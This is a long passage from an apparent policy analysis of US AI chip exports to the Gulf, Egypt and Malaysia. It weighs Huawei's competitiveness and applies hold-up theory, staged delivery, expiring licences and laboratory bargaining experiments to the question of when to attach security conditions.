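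Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that wants to keep the export controls, estimated a similar share for 2026, using assumptions generous to Huawei, and expected the share to fall to 2 per cent in 2027.

Huawei could not come close to replacing the American offer to the Gulf. On Epoch's figures, the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 is equivalent to about 3.9 H100s, so the UAE's yearly allowance of 500,000 chips comes to nearly 2 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's entire output for the year would supply less than half of that, and Chinese companies want those chips too. In September 2026, Huawei postponed a global launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

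Huawei may also be falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch expects the gap in speed between their best chips to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times by next year, although Sacks and Huang warned that the American lead was shrinking. Much of Huawei's recent production also used foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

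A smaller buyer faces a different choice. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Huawei offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within twelve months, using 2,008 Ascend chips. By Epoch's figures for chip speed, that many of Huawei's best chips would match about 300 of Nvidia's B300s. Huawei can easily supply an order of this size. Its chips also compare better with Nvidia's when the buyer mainly wants to run finished models, which often depends more on memory bandwidth than on speed. Epoch puts the two companies about level on bandwidth per dollar.

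Huawei has still found it hard to sell its chips abroad. It offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but drew limited interest and closed no deals, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips*. The Egyptian order would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026).

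The US State Department responded to Huawei's bid by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. In September Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Lee puts its size at 200 megawatts, while Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, gives an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. The signatories were all companies (Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric), so the deal may not have settled the government contract that Huawei wanted.

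Whatever happened to that contract, an offer equal to a few hundred Nvidia chips was enough to make Washington hurry. A weak alternative adds little to *f*, the recipient's fallback, but it can still reduce *q*, the chance that the supplier would refuse to sell, if officials fear losing the customer. The more Washington believes Sacks's warning, the less it can get by asking for conditions before it grants access.

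Malaysia's record also complicates the argument. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that a national AI project would use Huawei's Ascend chips. Sacks cited the speech the next day to justify repealing the Biden-era limits on chip exports. The minister's office then retracted the remark, and Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The threat was more real sixteen months later. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million project meant to give it more control over national data, although it had not signed anything.

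The Biden rule had been gone for more than a year by then, so it cannot explain Malaysia's interest. A government that wants control over its data may be wary of any American supplier, and selling to it sooner would not remove that worry. Washington can also keep such customers by making the alternative less attractive. In 2025 it warned that using the Ascend 910C, the chip Malaysia was considering, could violate American export rules anywhere in the world, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

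Huawei has since found a way to reach foreign customers without exporting chips. On 30 November 2026 it began renting Ascend 950 computing to customers overseas, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting makes it easy for small customers to try Huawei, but the chips they use still come out of the same limited supply.

### What it costs to change suppliers

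Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software, to get the most out of its chips. Epoch judges that Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is years behind. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. If a leading AI company could not switch to Huawei's chips with that help, most foreign governments could not do so quickly.

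But switching can become easier. DeepSeek later released V4, a model optimised for Ascend, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then placed large orders for Huawei's chips, according to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up 60 per cent. Epoch describes a possible feedback loop in which export controls push more work onto Ascend, the work exposes faults in CANN, and Huawei fixes them. That supports Huang's warning, though Epoch thinks the process is at an early stage and notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

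Chinese companies had used Nvidia's chips and software for years, so they are the nearest thing to a test of whether dependence keeps customers from leaving. Reuters (2026) reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money budgeted for Nvidia to domestic chips. The US government had just tightened the limits on remote access and was scrutinizing Nvidia's business in China more closely. Dependence did not stop these customers from starting to leave when the terms got worse. However, they are unusual customers because their own government has been holding back imports of Nvidia's chips and wants them to buy Chinese ones, and no American concession would change that.

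A Gulf or African government has no domestic chip industry, so it may stay dependent for longer. Adeli points out that the company supplying the first chips may also supply the software, maintenance, security and upgrades, so a whole system grows around the original purchase. Adeli was warning about Huawei in Egypt, but the same would be true of an American supplier.

Governments can anticipate that a supplier may make demands after granting access. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND adviser, told Axios that the Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets" and would not give up ties to either China or the United States. A recipient that keeps some work on a second supplier's chips pays more in the short run, but has less to lose if the first supplier makes demands.

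### Dependence on the recipient's money

Hirschman's theory requires lopsided dependence, but in the Gulf the dependence is mutual. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, the Saudi AI company, in May 2025, and Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion together, Axios reported. OpenAI and Oracle joined the first phase of the Abu Dhabi project. Just Security wrote that dissatisfied Gulf states could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

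Hirschman expected the groups that profit from trade to lobby inside the dependent country. In the chip trade, they also lobby inside the supplier country. Just Security concluded that leading AI companies had persuaded the US government that it shared their interest in selling technology abroad and attracting foreign sovereign wealth. A company with a half-built data centre in Abu Dhabi will want chip shipments to continue and will tell Washington so. Each new project can therefore raise *w*, the loss the recipient would suffer from a cut-off, while lowering *p*, the chance that Washington would order one.

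The size of this effect varies widely. Nvidia could do without its licensed sales to China, which make up very little of its revenue, but a cloud company that has put billions of dollars into a single foreign site is in a much weaker position.

### When asking later would get more

In the bargaining model, the most that a condition can cost the recipient is *q* × (*V* − *f*) before access, where *V* is the value of the chips, and *p* × *w* afterwards. Suppose the supplier has a second batch to offer that is worth as much as the first, and that the recipient's alternatives have not changed. Losing the second batch would cost the recipient *V* − *f*, plus a switching cost *s* for moving its software, staff and equipment to another supplier. Asking later then gets more if

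*p* × (*V* − *f* + *s*) > *q* × (*V* − *f*).

If Washington is as willing to cut off a customer as to refuse a first sale, any switching cost gives it more leverage to obtain conditions after granting access than before. If it is only half as willing, the switching cost must exceed the recipient's original gain from choosing American chips. The numbers below are again invented.

| Situation | *V* − *f* | *q* | *p* | Switching cost needed |
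|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak alternative, supplier certain to refuse a first sale | 60 | 1 | 0.3 | More than 140 |
| Weak alternative, hesitant supplier | 60 | 0.6 | 0.3 | More than 60 |
| Strong alternative, hesitant supplier | 20 | 0.6 | 0.3 | More than 20 |
| Weak alternative, supplier equally hesitant both times | 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | More than 0 |

Granting access first therefore looks best where the recipient has a good alternative at the start and a poor one later. Huawei's immature software makes it hard for a CUDA user to leave Nvidia later, but it also makes Huawei a poor alternative at the start. Both requirements are most likely to be met in a country that is new to AI, has no existing software to move, and wants a small data centre that Huawei could supply. Egypt fits that description much better than the UAE.

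Even in that case, the supplier should not put off every condition. Dependence grows after delivery whether or not the recipient signed anything beforehand, so a supplier that settles its terms first will have the same *s* to use later. Delaying a request helps only with conditions that the recipient would reject before access but accept afterwards. Take the strong alternative in the table and a switching cost of 60. The most the recipient would accept is 12 before access and 24 after it. The recipient would therefore reject a condition costing it 20 before access and accept it afterwards. It would accept one costing 10 at either point, so the supplier could ask for that one straight away.

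Making demands after the recipient is locked in also works only if the recipient doesn't expect them. If it expects later demands to cancel out the 20 it would gain by choosing American chips, it may as well buy from Huawei. A supplier that surprises one customer with late demands also gives the next customer reason to expect them.

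## The case for granting access in stages

A supplier that releases its chips in batches still has something valuable to withhold for most of the deal. Staging also turns many continuing duties into conditions that the operator must meet before it receives more chips. For example, an operator can screen the customers of its first data hall only after the first batch arrives, but the supplier can check that screening before it releases the second.

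Granting access in stages suits safety tests, which can't be run until the recipient has chips. With a small first batch, a recipient could train a model, test it for dangerous abilities and report the results while the supplier still holds most of the chips. Staging fails if the first batch is large enough to train a dangerous model.

*U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, from the Washington think tank New Lines Institute, applied the idea of staged access to the UAE's preliminary allowance of 500,000 chips a year. It proposed that the United States extend the allowance to 2030 and adjust the number of chips based on the UAE's record in preventing diversion. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, a cruder version of the idea, would have capped the total computing power that countries and companies could accumulate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this cap as a form of conditional access.

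### Agreements that enforce themselves

Foreign investors faced a similar problem with governments that could seize their property. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (working paper 1990, article 1994), Thomas and Worrall asked what a company can do when no court will enforce its contract with such a government. They proposed a self-enforcing agreement, in which each side always gains more by continuing than by breaking its word.

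In the model, the company invests at the start of each period. The government then either takes its agreed share of the output or seizes all of it, and after a seizure the company never invests again. A government that weighs only gains will keep the agreement if its share now, plus the discounted value of what it expects later, at least equals the output it could seize.

Suppose the government's share this year is zero, it expects benefits worth 50 from next year onwards, and it values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. The company can then safely produce output worth up to 45. If the expected benefits were worth 80, the company could safely produce up to 72.

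The company therefore does best to postpone the government's reward, which Thomas and Worrall call a "carrot". At first it invests too little and pays the government nothing. It invests more as the promised payments approach and the government has more to lose, and the payments start only around the time investment peaks. If both sides knew which period would be the last, the government would seize everything in that period, and the company, knowing this, would not invest.

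Some companies have staged their investments for this reason. Thomas and Worrall cite research on chemical and petrochemical firms that departed from the best engineering plan so they would have "something new to offer" when a host government made demands. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages, and an executive said the company wanted to be sure the incentives were still there.

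Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American oil companies in 1962, and the United States cut off its aid the following year. The Sri Lankan government then had nothing further to lose, so it nationalised almost all the remaining petroleum facilities. A chip supplier that withholds one batch but keeps later ones on offer is less likely to lose its leverage in this way.

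### Starting small

The company in that model knows how much the government would gain by cheating, but a chip supplier often doesn't know how much a recipient would gain. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied partners who are unsure of each other's motives and who start with low stakes and raise them over time. In a summary of this research, Watson explained that a partner with no interest in lasting cooperation may "cheat early on when the stakes are low". He noted that countries tend to negotiate arms reductions in phases because a country that carried out one huge agreement while the other cheated would face disaster.

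But the stakes must not rise too quickly. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship in which one side sets the level of trust each period and the other cooperates or betrays. Suppose full access earns the recipient 1 a year if it behaves honestly, or 12 in a single year if it misuses the chips and loses access for good. It values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, so behaving honestly for ever is worth 10. Because 12 is more than 10, this recipient will cheat at some point, and the supplier wants that to happen early.

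If access stays at half the full level, the recipient gains 6 by cheating now and 5.9 by waiting a year to cheat (0.5 plus 90 per cent of 6), so it cheats now. If it expects full access next year, waiting brings 11.3 (0.5 plus 90 per cent of 12), so it behaves well until the larger batch arrives. To make this recipient cheat now, the supplier would have to keep next year's increase below 2 per cent. For a recipient that could gain 50 by cheating at full access, the limit is about 9 per cent. AI programmes plan to grow far faster than either limit, so a small first batch will expose a careless or impatient cheat but can fail to expose a patient one. Starting with a small batch still limits what the supplier loses if the recipient cheats straight away.

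Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The players could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. According to Hua and Watson, the players put less at stake in the first round to achieve cooperation. Under the theory that the experiment tested, the second round should be larger, "but not too much larger".

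### An example with four tranches

In the earlier bargaining model, the chips were worth 60 more to the recipient than its fallback. Suppose the supplier delivers that value in four tranches of 15, much as the IMF pays out its loans in instalments. After each tranche, the recipient has a duty that lowers its payoff by 5. If it breaches the duty, the supplier withholds all the remaining tranches with probability *p*. The recipient's expected loss from a breach is *p* times the value of those tranches, and it complies if that loss is at least 5.

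| After tranche | Value still to come | Expected loss if *p* = 0.3 | Expected loss if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *p* = 0.3, the recipient stops complying after the third tranche, because it then loses only 4.5 by breaching. With *p* = 0.5, it stops only after the last. If the supplier had sent everything at once and had nothing more to offer, the recipient would have had no reason to perform any of its duties.

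The example leaves out the cost of later duties, and that cost makes the remaining tranches somewhat less attractive. Including it would lower the first figure in the *p* = 0.3 column from 13.5 to about 10.7, but with these numbers compliance would still fail at the same points.

It also assumes that the supplier discovers every breach. If the supplier detects and attributes only 40 per cent of breaches, and would punish half of those it can prove, the effective *p* is 0.2. The expected losses are then 9, 6, 3 and 0, and compliance fails after the third tranche. Staging can improve detection, though, because the supplier can insist on an inspection before each new tranche, and the recipient has a reason to let the inspectors in.

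### The last tranche

After the fourth tranche, even a supplier that is certain to punish has nothing left to withhold. A supplier that cared only about the duties would therefore see no point in sending that tranche, and, as with reputation, the same reasoning can then apply to each earlier round, back to the first. The supplier in the example also earns money from the chips, so it has a reason to send the fourth tranche anyway.

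*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) models a seller that invests before the buyer pays. The buyer gets the full benefit of the investment whether or not it pays, and no contract can force it to pay. If the seller has to invest everything at once, it invests nothing. If it can invest in instalments and stop when the buyer fails to pay, the buyer pays for each instalment to get the next. Similarly, a chip supplier would send a batch, wait for the recipient to meet its safety and security obligations, and then send another.

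Instalments work only if nobody knows in advance which one will be the last. In the paper's numerical example, the ideal total investment is 1, and after every instalment there is a 10 per cent chance that the relationship ends for some outside reason. The first instalment is 0.20, and the paper's formula gives about 0.11 and 0.08 for the next two. The buyer will pay for an instalment only if it would lose at least as much by ending the relationship. It has less to lose as the total investment approaches its limit, so the instalments have to shrink. On average, the two sides achieve 90 per cent of the largest possible joint gain without relying on a court.

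Governments use similar arrangements for building work. Pitchford and Snyder mention contracts for projects such as passenger rail in Atlanta and affordable housing in Baltimore. These contracts set no fixed quantity and let a party stop after any stage.

A chip supplier could likewise avoid naming a final delivery. Suppose every tranche is worth 15 and *p* is 0.3. The recipient will keep performing a duty that costs 5 if, after each tranche, it sees at least a 53 per cent chance of another. If it sees an 80 per cent chance, it expects four more tranches, worth 60 in total, and a breach would reduce that expected value by 18. New generations of chips make an open-ended schedule plausible, but the chance of another tranche falls if the recipient plans to change suppliers.

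Another remedy is to make the later tranches larger. If the four tranches are worth 5, 10, 15 and 30, the expected losses at *p* = 0.3 become 16.5, 13.5, 9 and 0, so the recipient now performs the third duty as well. However, the supplier loses its leverage when it hands over the last tranche, which is now half of the total value.

In Pitchford and Snyder's model, instalments shrink over time because the buyer owes more after a larger one. They contrast this with a study of venture capital in which the instalments eventually grow, because the investor builds up collateral that strengthens its position. With chips, the risk of a large late tranche depends largely on whether a duty gets more expensive as the number of chips grows. Reporting a data centre's location costs about the same for 1,000 chips as for 10,000, so a large late tranche does little harm. But turning away barred customers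 costs more when there are more chips to rent out, so a large late tranche makes cheating more tempting.

A deposit can also secure the last duty. If the recipient sees a 30 per cent chance of losing the deposit for skipping a duty that costs 5, a deposit of about 17 is enough to make complying worthwhile. The deposit has to stay in place for as long as the duty lasts, and a neutral third party should hold it, because otherwise the supplier could invent a breach to keep the money.

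### Authorisations that expire

The supplier's government can also set a date for its permission to expire. The United States did this for two Emirati firms in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which ends their licence-free access to chips on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. Unlike an open-ended permission, one with an expiry date lapses if officials do nothing, so the recipient has to apply to keep its access and the officials who favour continued access have to argue for it.

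The difference can be large when several agencies have to agree. Suppose three agencies each have an even chance of supporting the recipient and decide independently. If all three must agree to revoke a permission, the chance of revocation is one in eight. If all three must agree to renew it, the chance that it lapses is seven in eight. Real agencies influence one another, and a president can overrule them all, so the actual gap would usually be smaller.

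The US government has already made this change for two South Korean companies with chip factories in China, Samsung and SK Hynix. They could previously import American chipmaking equipment without individual licences, under a programme that the Biden administration expanded in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of that arrangement. They then received licences for 2026 only, and from 2027 they have to apply every year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025).

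Expiry adds little if officials renew every permission out of habit, and it does not switch off chips already delivered. Some researchers want to build expiry into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a chip for a set number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains a new key. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes chips that need periodic authorisation from the provider. Either design would let a supplier withhold authorisation even after the last delivery.

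### What staging costs the recipient

Training a large model takes many chips working together, so a quarter of the chips may be worth much less than a quarter of the whole order. Pitchford and Snyder concede that their solution can fail when an investment is "lumpy", or hard to divide. Inspecting and licensing every batch also costs money. In their theory, even a small fixed cost per instalment makes the arrangement collapse, because the gains from continuing eventually fall below that cost. They add that people in experiments often cooperate for several rounds even when the theory predicts they will stop at once.

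One solution is to make each tranche large enough to fill a data centre. In November 2025 the United States approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The five-gigawatt site planned in Abu Dhabi has room for fifty data centres of that size, so a supplier could deliver its chips in stages without leaving any building half empty. But a tranche that fills one data centre can still be too small for the buyer's plans. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years.

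Investors also have to pay for land, power and cooling before they know whether the next batch will come. Under the formula in Pitchford and Snyder's example, the expected joint gain falls from 90 to 70 per cent of the maximum if the chance of an outside interruption after each instalment rises from 10 to 30 per cent. A supplier that wants to keep its leverage without frightening off investors could publish its tests and promise a decision by a fixed date.

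The agreement could also have a notice period instead of an expiry date. *Contracting on Time* compares a series of fixed-term contracts, repeatedly renegotiated, with an "evergreen" contract that runs indefinitely until one side gives advance notice. Either can encourage investment that hold-up would otherwise discourage. An evergreen contract gives a data centre's owner time to adjust, but the supplier again has to act to end access.

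A supplier can also take advantage of the recipient at every stage. In the example, with *p* = 0.5, the recipient would accept a duty costing up to 15 after the second tranche, three times what it had agreed to. Smirnov and Wait (2004), in *Hold-up and Sequential Specific Investments*, found that investing in sequence makes some projects possible but can leave one party worse off. Even the possibility of investing in sequence can prevent a deal, which they call "a new form of hold-up".

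The Gulf approvals show how this might happen. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, although the department also set security and reporting requirements. A recipient can protect itself by investing at the same pace as the chips arrive, so that it also has something to withhold.

Demands of this kind also weaken the supplier's own security conditions. The recipient has a reason to comply with those conditions only if doing so improves its chance of getting the next tranche. Suppose the supplier would withhold the remaining chips 50 per cent of the time after a breach, but 30 per cent of the time even without one, because of a dispute over investment. A breach then raises the risk by only 20 percentage points. After the third tranche, the expected loss from a breach is 3, compared with 7.5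 if there were no such disputes, so the recipient no longer has a reason to perform a duty that costs 5.

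## Does bargaining power shift once one side has delivered? Experiments and contracts

The case for settling conditions first depends on hold-up theory's prediction that whoever delivers first loses bargaining power. Economists have tested this in laboratories since the early 1990s. They give pairs of volunteers real money, let one member spend some on a joint project, and only then let the two bargain over the proceeds. Yang (2021), in *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, reviewed 26 of these studies. In them, some people exploited partners who had already invested, and others invested too little for fear of being exploited. Both happened less often than they would have if everyone cared only about money.

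### How far people exploit a partner who has paid

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson ran a simple version with students at the Stockholm School of Economics. One student, the seller, could spend 60 Swedish kronor (between $7 and $8 at the time) to create 100 kronor. Another student, the buyer, then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost the 60 kronor. Each pair played once and anonymously, so neither player had a reputation to protect.

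If both players cared only about money, the buyer would offer almost nothing, and a seller who foresaw this would not invest.

Fourteen of 40 sellers invested. Five of the 14 buyers they faced offered 20 kronor or less, but the most common offer, made by four buyers, was 80, which repaid the seller's investment of 60 and split the remaining 40 evenly. Investors lost 13 kronor on average, compared with the loss of about 59 predicted under selfish play.

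People behaved worse in other set-ups. Dufwenberg and colleagues gave the second player a choice between an equal split and an option that left the investor almost nothing. Yang reports that more than half chose to exploit the investor, although the investor could punish them at a cost.

People also disagree about what division is fair. Some want to split the whole 100 equally, while others want to repay the investor first and split the rest. In *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004), once the investment had been made, both players stated what they wanted. Without messages beforehand, few invested and the players coordinated poorly. With chips, the supplier may similarly think the recipient owes it good security in return for access, while the recipient may think it has already paid with its money and investment pledges.

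### Promises held better than threats

In two further versions of the Stockholm experiment, one player could send the other a written message. In one version the buyer could write before the seller decided whether to invest, and in the other the seller could write when investing.

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
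| Average offer to the investor, in kronor | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Investor's average profit, in kronor | −13 | −6 | +9 |

Ten of the 16 sellers who invested after hearing from a buyer had received an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten buyers kept their word. Seven more buyers made the same promises to sellers who did not invest.

Sellers' threats did much worse. Nine sellers warned that they would reject any offer below a stated amount. Buyers offered five of them less anyway, and only one of the five carried out the threat. One of the other four, who had threatened to refuse anything under 80, accepted 30.

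Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference with a model in which people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. Suppose breaking one's word feels like losing 24 kronor, which is close to their estimate. Suppose also that, for the seller, each krona by which the buyer ends up ahead feels like losing one krona.

If the buyer offers *x* after the seller has threatened to refuse it, accepting leaves the seller with *x* − 60 and the buyer with 100 − *x*, so the buyer is ahead by 160 − 2*x*. After subtracting that gap and the 24, the seller values accepting at 3*x* − 244. Rejecting leaves the seller with a loss of 60 and 60 behind the buyer, which the seller values at −120. The seller will therefore back down for any offer above about 41 kronor, although 41 is less than the 60 the seller invested.

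The same dislike of breaking one's word makes a promise much stronger. Suppose a buyer loses a quarter of a krona's worth of satisfaction for every krona he is ahead of the seller. If he keeps a promise to pay 80, both end up with 20. If he breaks it and offers 34, which this seller would accept if no threat had been made, he has 66 kronor and is ahead by 92. Subtracting 23 for the inequality and 24 for the broken promise leaves him with 19, slightly less than the 20 he gets by keeping his word.

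For chips, the evidence on threats favours settling conditions before access. A supplier that has already delivered has to threaten a cut-off that would also cost it money, and in Stockholm people in that position usually gave way. In the earlier bargaining model, that means a low *p*, the chance that the supplier withholds what it still has. The record of promises, however, favours granting access first. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, also found that people seem to value keeping a promise for its own sake, not only because the other person expects it.

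But the Stockholm buyers had to keep their promises only once, within the same session, and the seller saw the result. A buyer who paid 80 when the seller would have accepted 50 gave up less than $4. A data centre operator that promises to screen its customers has to keep turning away business for years, mostly where the supplier can't see it. The managers who made the promise may also leave during that time.

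The numbers are also small, and only the sellers' messages raised investment by a statistically significant amount over the version without messages. The students had not chosen which version they played, so self-selection probably does not explain the gap between promises and threats. However, the sessions with messages took place during seminars and the others did not.

### When the payer can still refuse

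A contract should work better than messages, which take little effort to send. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested this with 960 participants. One player in each pair could make an investment that directly benefited the other, and some pairs had a contract before that player decided whether to invest.

Without a contract, about 40 per cent of investors chose the high investment, according to Yang's summary of the experiment. A contract that fixed the price in advance did not raise that share. An option contract, which let the other player decide afterwards whether to buy at the agreed price, raised it to about 90 per cent.

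A fixed price fails to encourage investment because the investor gets paid whether the investment is high or low. With an option, the other player can see the investment and refuse to pay if it is low. The investor also knows the price in advance, and so knows what a high investment will earn.

In this experiment, agreeing the terms early achieved little unless the payer could also withhold payment until it had seen the work. In a chip deal, the recipient's security work corresponds to the investment and the chips to the payment. A supplier that signs terms and then ships whether or not the work is done has the equivalent of the fixed-price contract, while one that inspects the work before deciding whether to ship has something closer to the option.

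In some pairs, the buyer could renegotiate the option contract by declining to pay the agreed price and then offering a lower one for the same goods. Standard theory predicts that this makes the contract useless, because the investor expects to be held up. High investment became less common, but it was still more common than with a fixed price or no contract. A supplier known to revise its terms under pressure may therefore lose some, but not all, of the benefit of having set them.

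The experimenters set the terms, and every participant who was offered the plain option contract accepted it, so the result does not come from trustworthy people choosing better contracts. Davis and Leider (2018), whose study Yang also reports, compared four kinds of supply contract and found that option contracts and service-level agreements raised investment most.

### Terms fixed early and terms left open

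The Gulf deals of May 2025 left most of their security terms to a later working group. One experiment suggests that leaving terms open has a drawback even when the party with discretion uses it generously. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) recruited 328 students in Zurich, who earned an average of 59 Swiss francs for about two hours. Over 15 rounds, they traded a product worth 140 points to the buyer. The seller's cost was usually 20 points, but it was 80 in one case out of five.

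Each buyer chose between two kinds of contract. Under a rigid contract, an auction between sellers fixed the price at a level too low for trade if the seller's costs rose. Under a flexible contract, the auction set only a minimum price, and the buyer chose the final price after learning the seller's cost. The seller could then reduce the quality. Doing so lowered the seller's earnings by 5 points and the buyer's by 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it.

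| When costs stayed low | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Sellers who supplied normal quality | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 96.8 | 78.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Sellers with flexible contracts got higher prices than sellers with fixed-price contracts but still spoiled the product four times as often. Fehr and colleagues conclude that the contract set sellers' expectations. Sellers with a fixed price of 40 expected 40 and got it, while sellers whose contract allowed any price up to 140 often resented getting 51.

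The drawback of rigid contracts was that pairs using them could not trade when costs rose, while pairs with flexible contracts still could. Buyers nevertheless earned more overall from rigid contracts, 77.9 points against 68.9, though a different mix of costs could reverse that.

With chips, a recipient could do the equivalent of spoiling the product by screening carelessly or reporting slowly, which a supplier has trouble detecting. Precise conditions leave the recipient less room to feel cheated later, because vague ones let each government sign with its own interpretation in mind, and the recipient may then treat the detailed version as a new demand.

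Later studies complicate this. *To Choose or Not to Choose* (Erlei and Reinhold, 2012) reran the experiment and again found that contracts shaped expectations, but its sellers' uncooperative behaviour differed substantially. When Brandts, Charness and Ellman let buyers and sellers talk freely about how they would use a flexible contract, flexible contracts worked much better than rigid ones. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that informal agreements could ease the trade-off, though contracts still shaped expectations when the parties could revise them. A supplier that cannot write every term in advance can at least explain how it expects to use its discretion.

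How the parties reached their terms also mattered. When Fehr and colleagues replaced the auction with a random draw from the same prices, sellers began to spoil the product under rigid contracts as well. Governments do not set export licence conditions by auction, so recipients may resent even precise ones. But *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) points out that the random draw removed both the competition and the seller's own agreement to the price. If sellers spoiled the product because they had not agreed to the price, negotiated conditions should hold better than imposed ones.

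### The same bargain with and without an earlier agreement

Bartling and Schmidt designed the closest test of whether an early agreement matters in itself. In their experiment in Munich, a seller offered to deliver a product on Wednesday at a stated price. In 60 per cent of cases, the product turned out to be worth 100 to the buyer if delivered on another day, but only 50 on Wednesday. The seller could then demand a higher price for changing the day. If the buyer refused, the seller delivered on Wednesday under the original contract.

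A second group faced the same choices and payoffs but had never made a contract. The experimenters assigned them what they would get if talks failed. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from the earlier agreement, not from a stronger bargaining position.

Sellers with an earlier contract asked for an average increase of 14.9 points, compared with 27.0 for sellers without one. A purely selfish seller would have asked for 49 or 50. About 21 per cent of sellers with a contract changed the day at no extra charge, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Buyers with a contract were also more willing to refuse a given increase.

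The earlier agreement cut the demand by nearly half, although it gave neither side any new threat. The earlier model included a loss *r* for breaking a signed agreement, and this result suggests that *r* can be above zero even between strangers with no reputations. But the Munich contract was enforceable, since a buyer who refused the increase still got the product on Wednesday. A government that has already shipped its chips has no court that will make the recipient keep its side of the bargain.

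Buyers who got a low price at the start also faced larger demands later. When two sellers competed for the original contract, the average price fell from 64.3 to 24.8. Those sellers then asked for 35.6 more when the buyer needed a different day, over twice as much as sellers who had not faced competition. In rounds where the day changed, they tried to win back about half of what the buyer had gained. A supplier that uses its early leverage to impose very harsh terms should expect the recipient to try to recover some of its losses after delivery.

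People sometimes refuse to accept worse terms under pressure, even when they lose business by refusing. Bartling and Schmidt cite a field experiment in India by Iyer and Schoar, in which wholesalers of custom-made pens often refused to renegotiate the price when they faced hold-up.

### Who decides whether a promise has been kept

A supplier and a recipient could also leave the judgement to a third party. Eisenkopf and Nüesch, whose work Yang describes, had a third person decide how much of the proceeds the investor got back. When a computer picked that person at random and their pay was fixed, investors invested more and got more back than when their partner decided.

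The benefit disappeared when the third person depended on the partner. The partner chose the third person, and candidates could send messages asking for the job and earned more if picked. Investors then put in less than they did with no third person. An auditor whom the data centre operator chooses and pays could have the same effect. Under the American rule on chips for China, an independent party judges the laboratory test but not most of the continuing duties.

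Shared ownership can also protect the side that moves first. In experiments by Fehr and colleagues in 2008, also covered in Yang's survey, pairs could choose whether one or both of them would own the project. Most chose joint ownership, and under it most first movers invested the efficient amount and most second movers matched them. Theory had predicted that joint ownership would weaken their incentives. These results give some support to proposals to place chips in joint ventures, though the pairs in the laboratory did not represent rival governments.

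### Infrastructure concessions in Latin America

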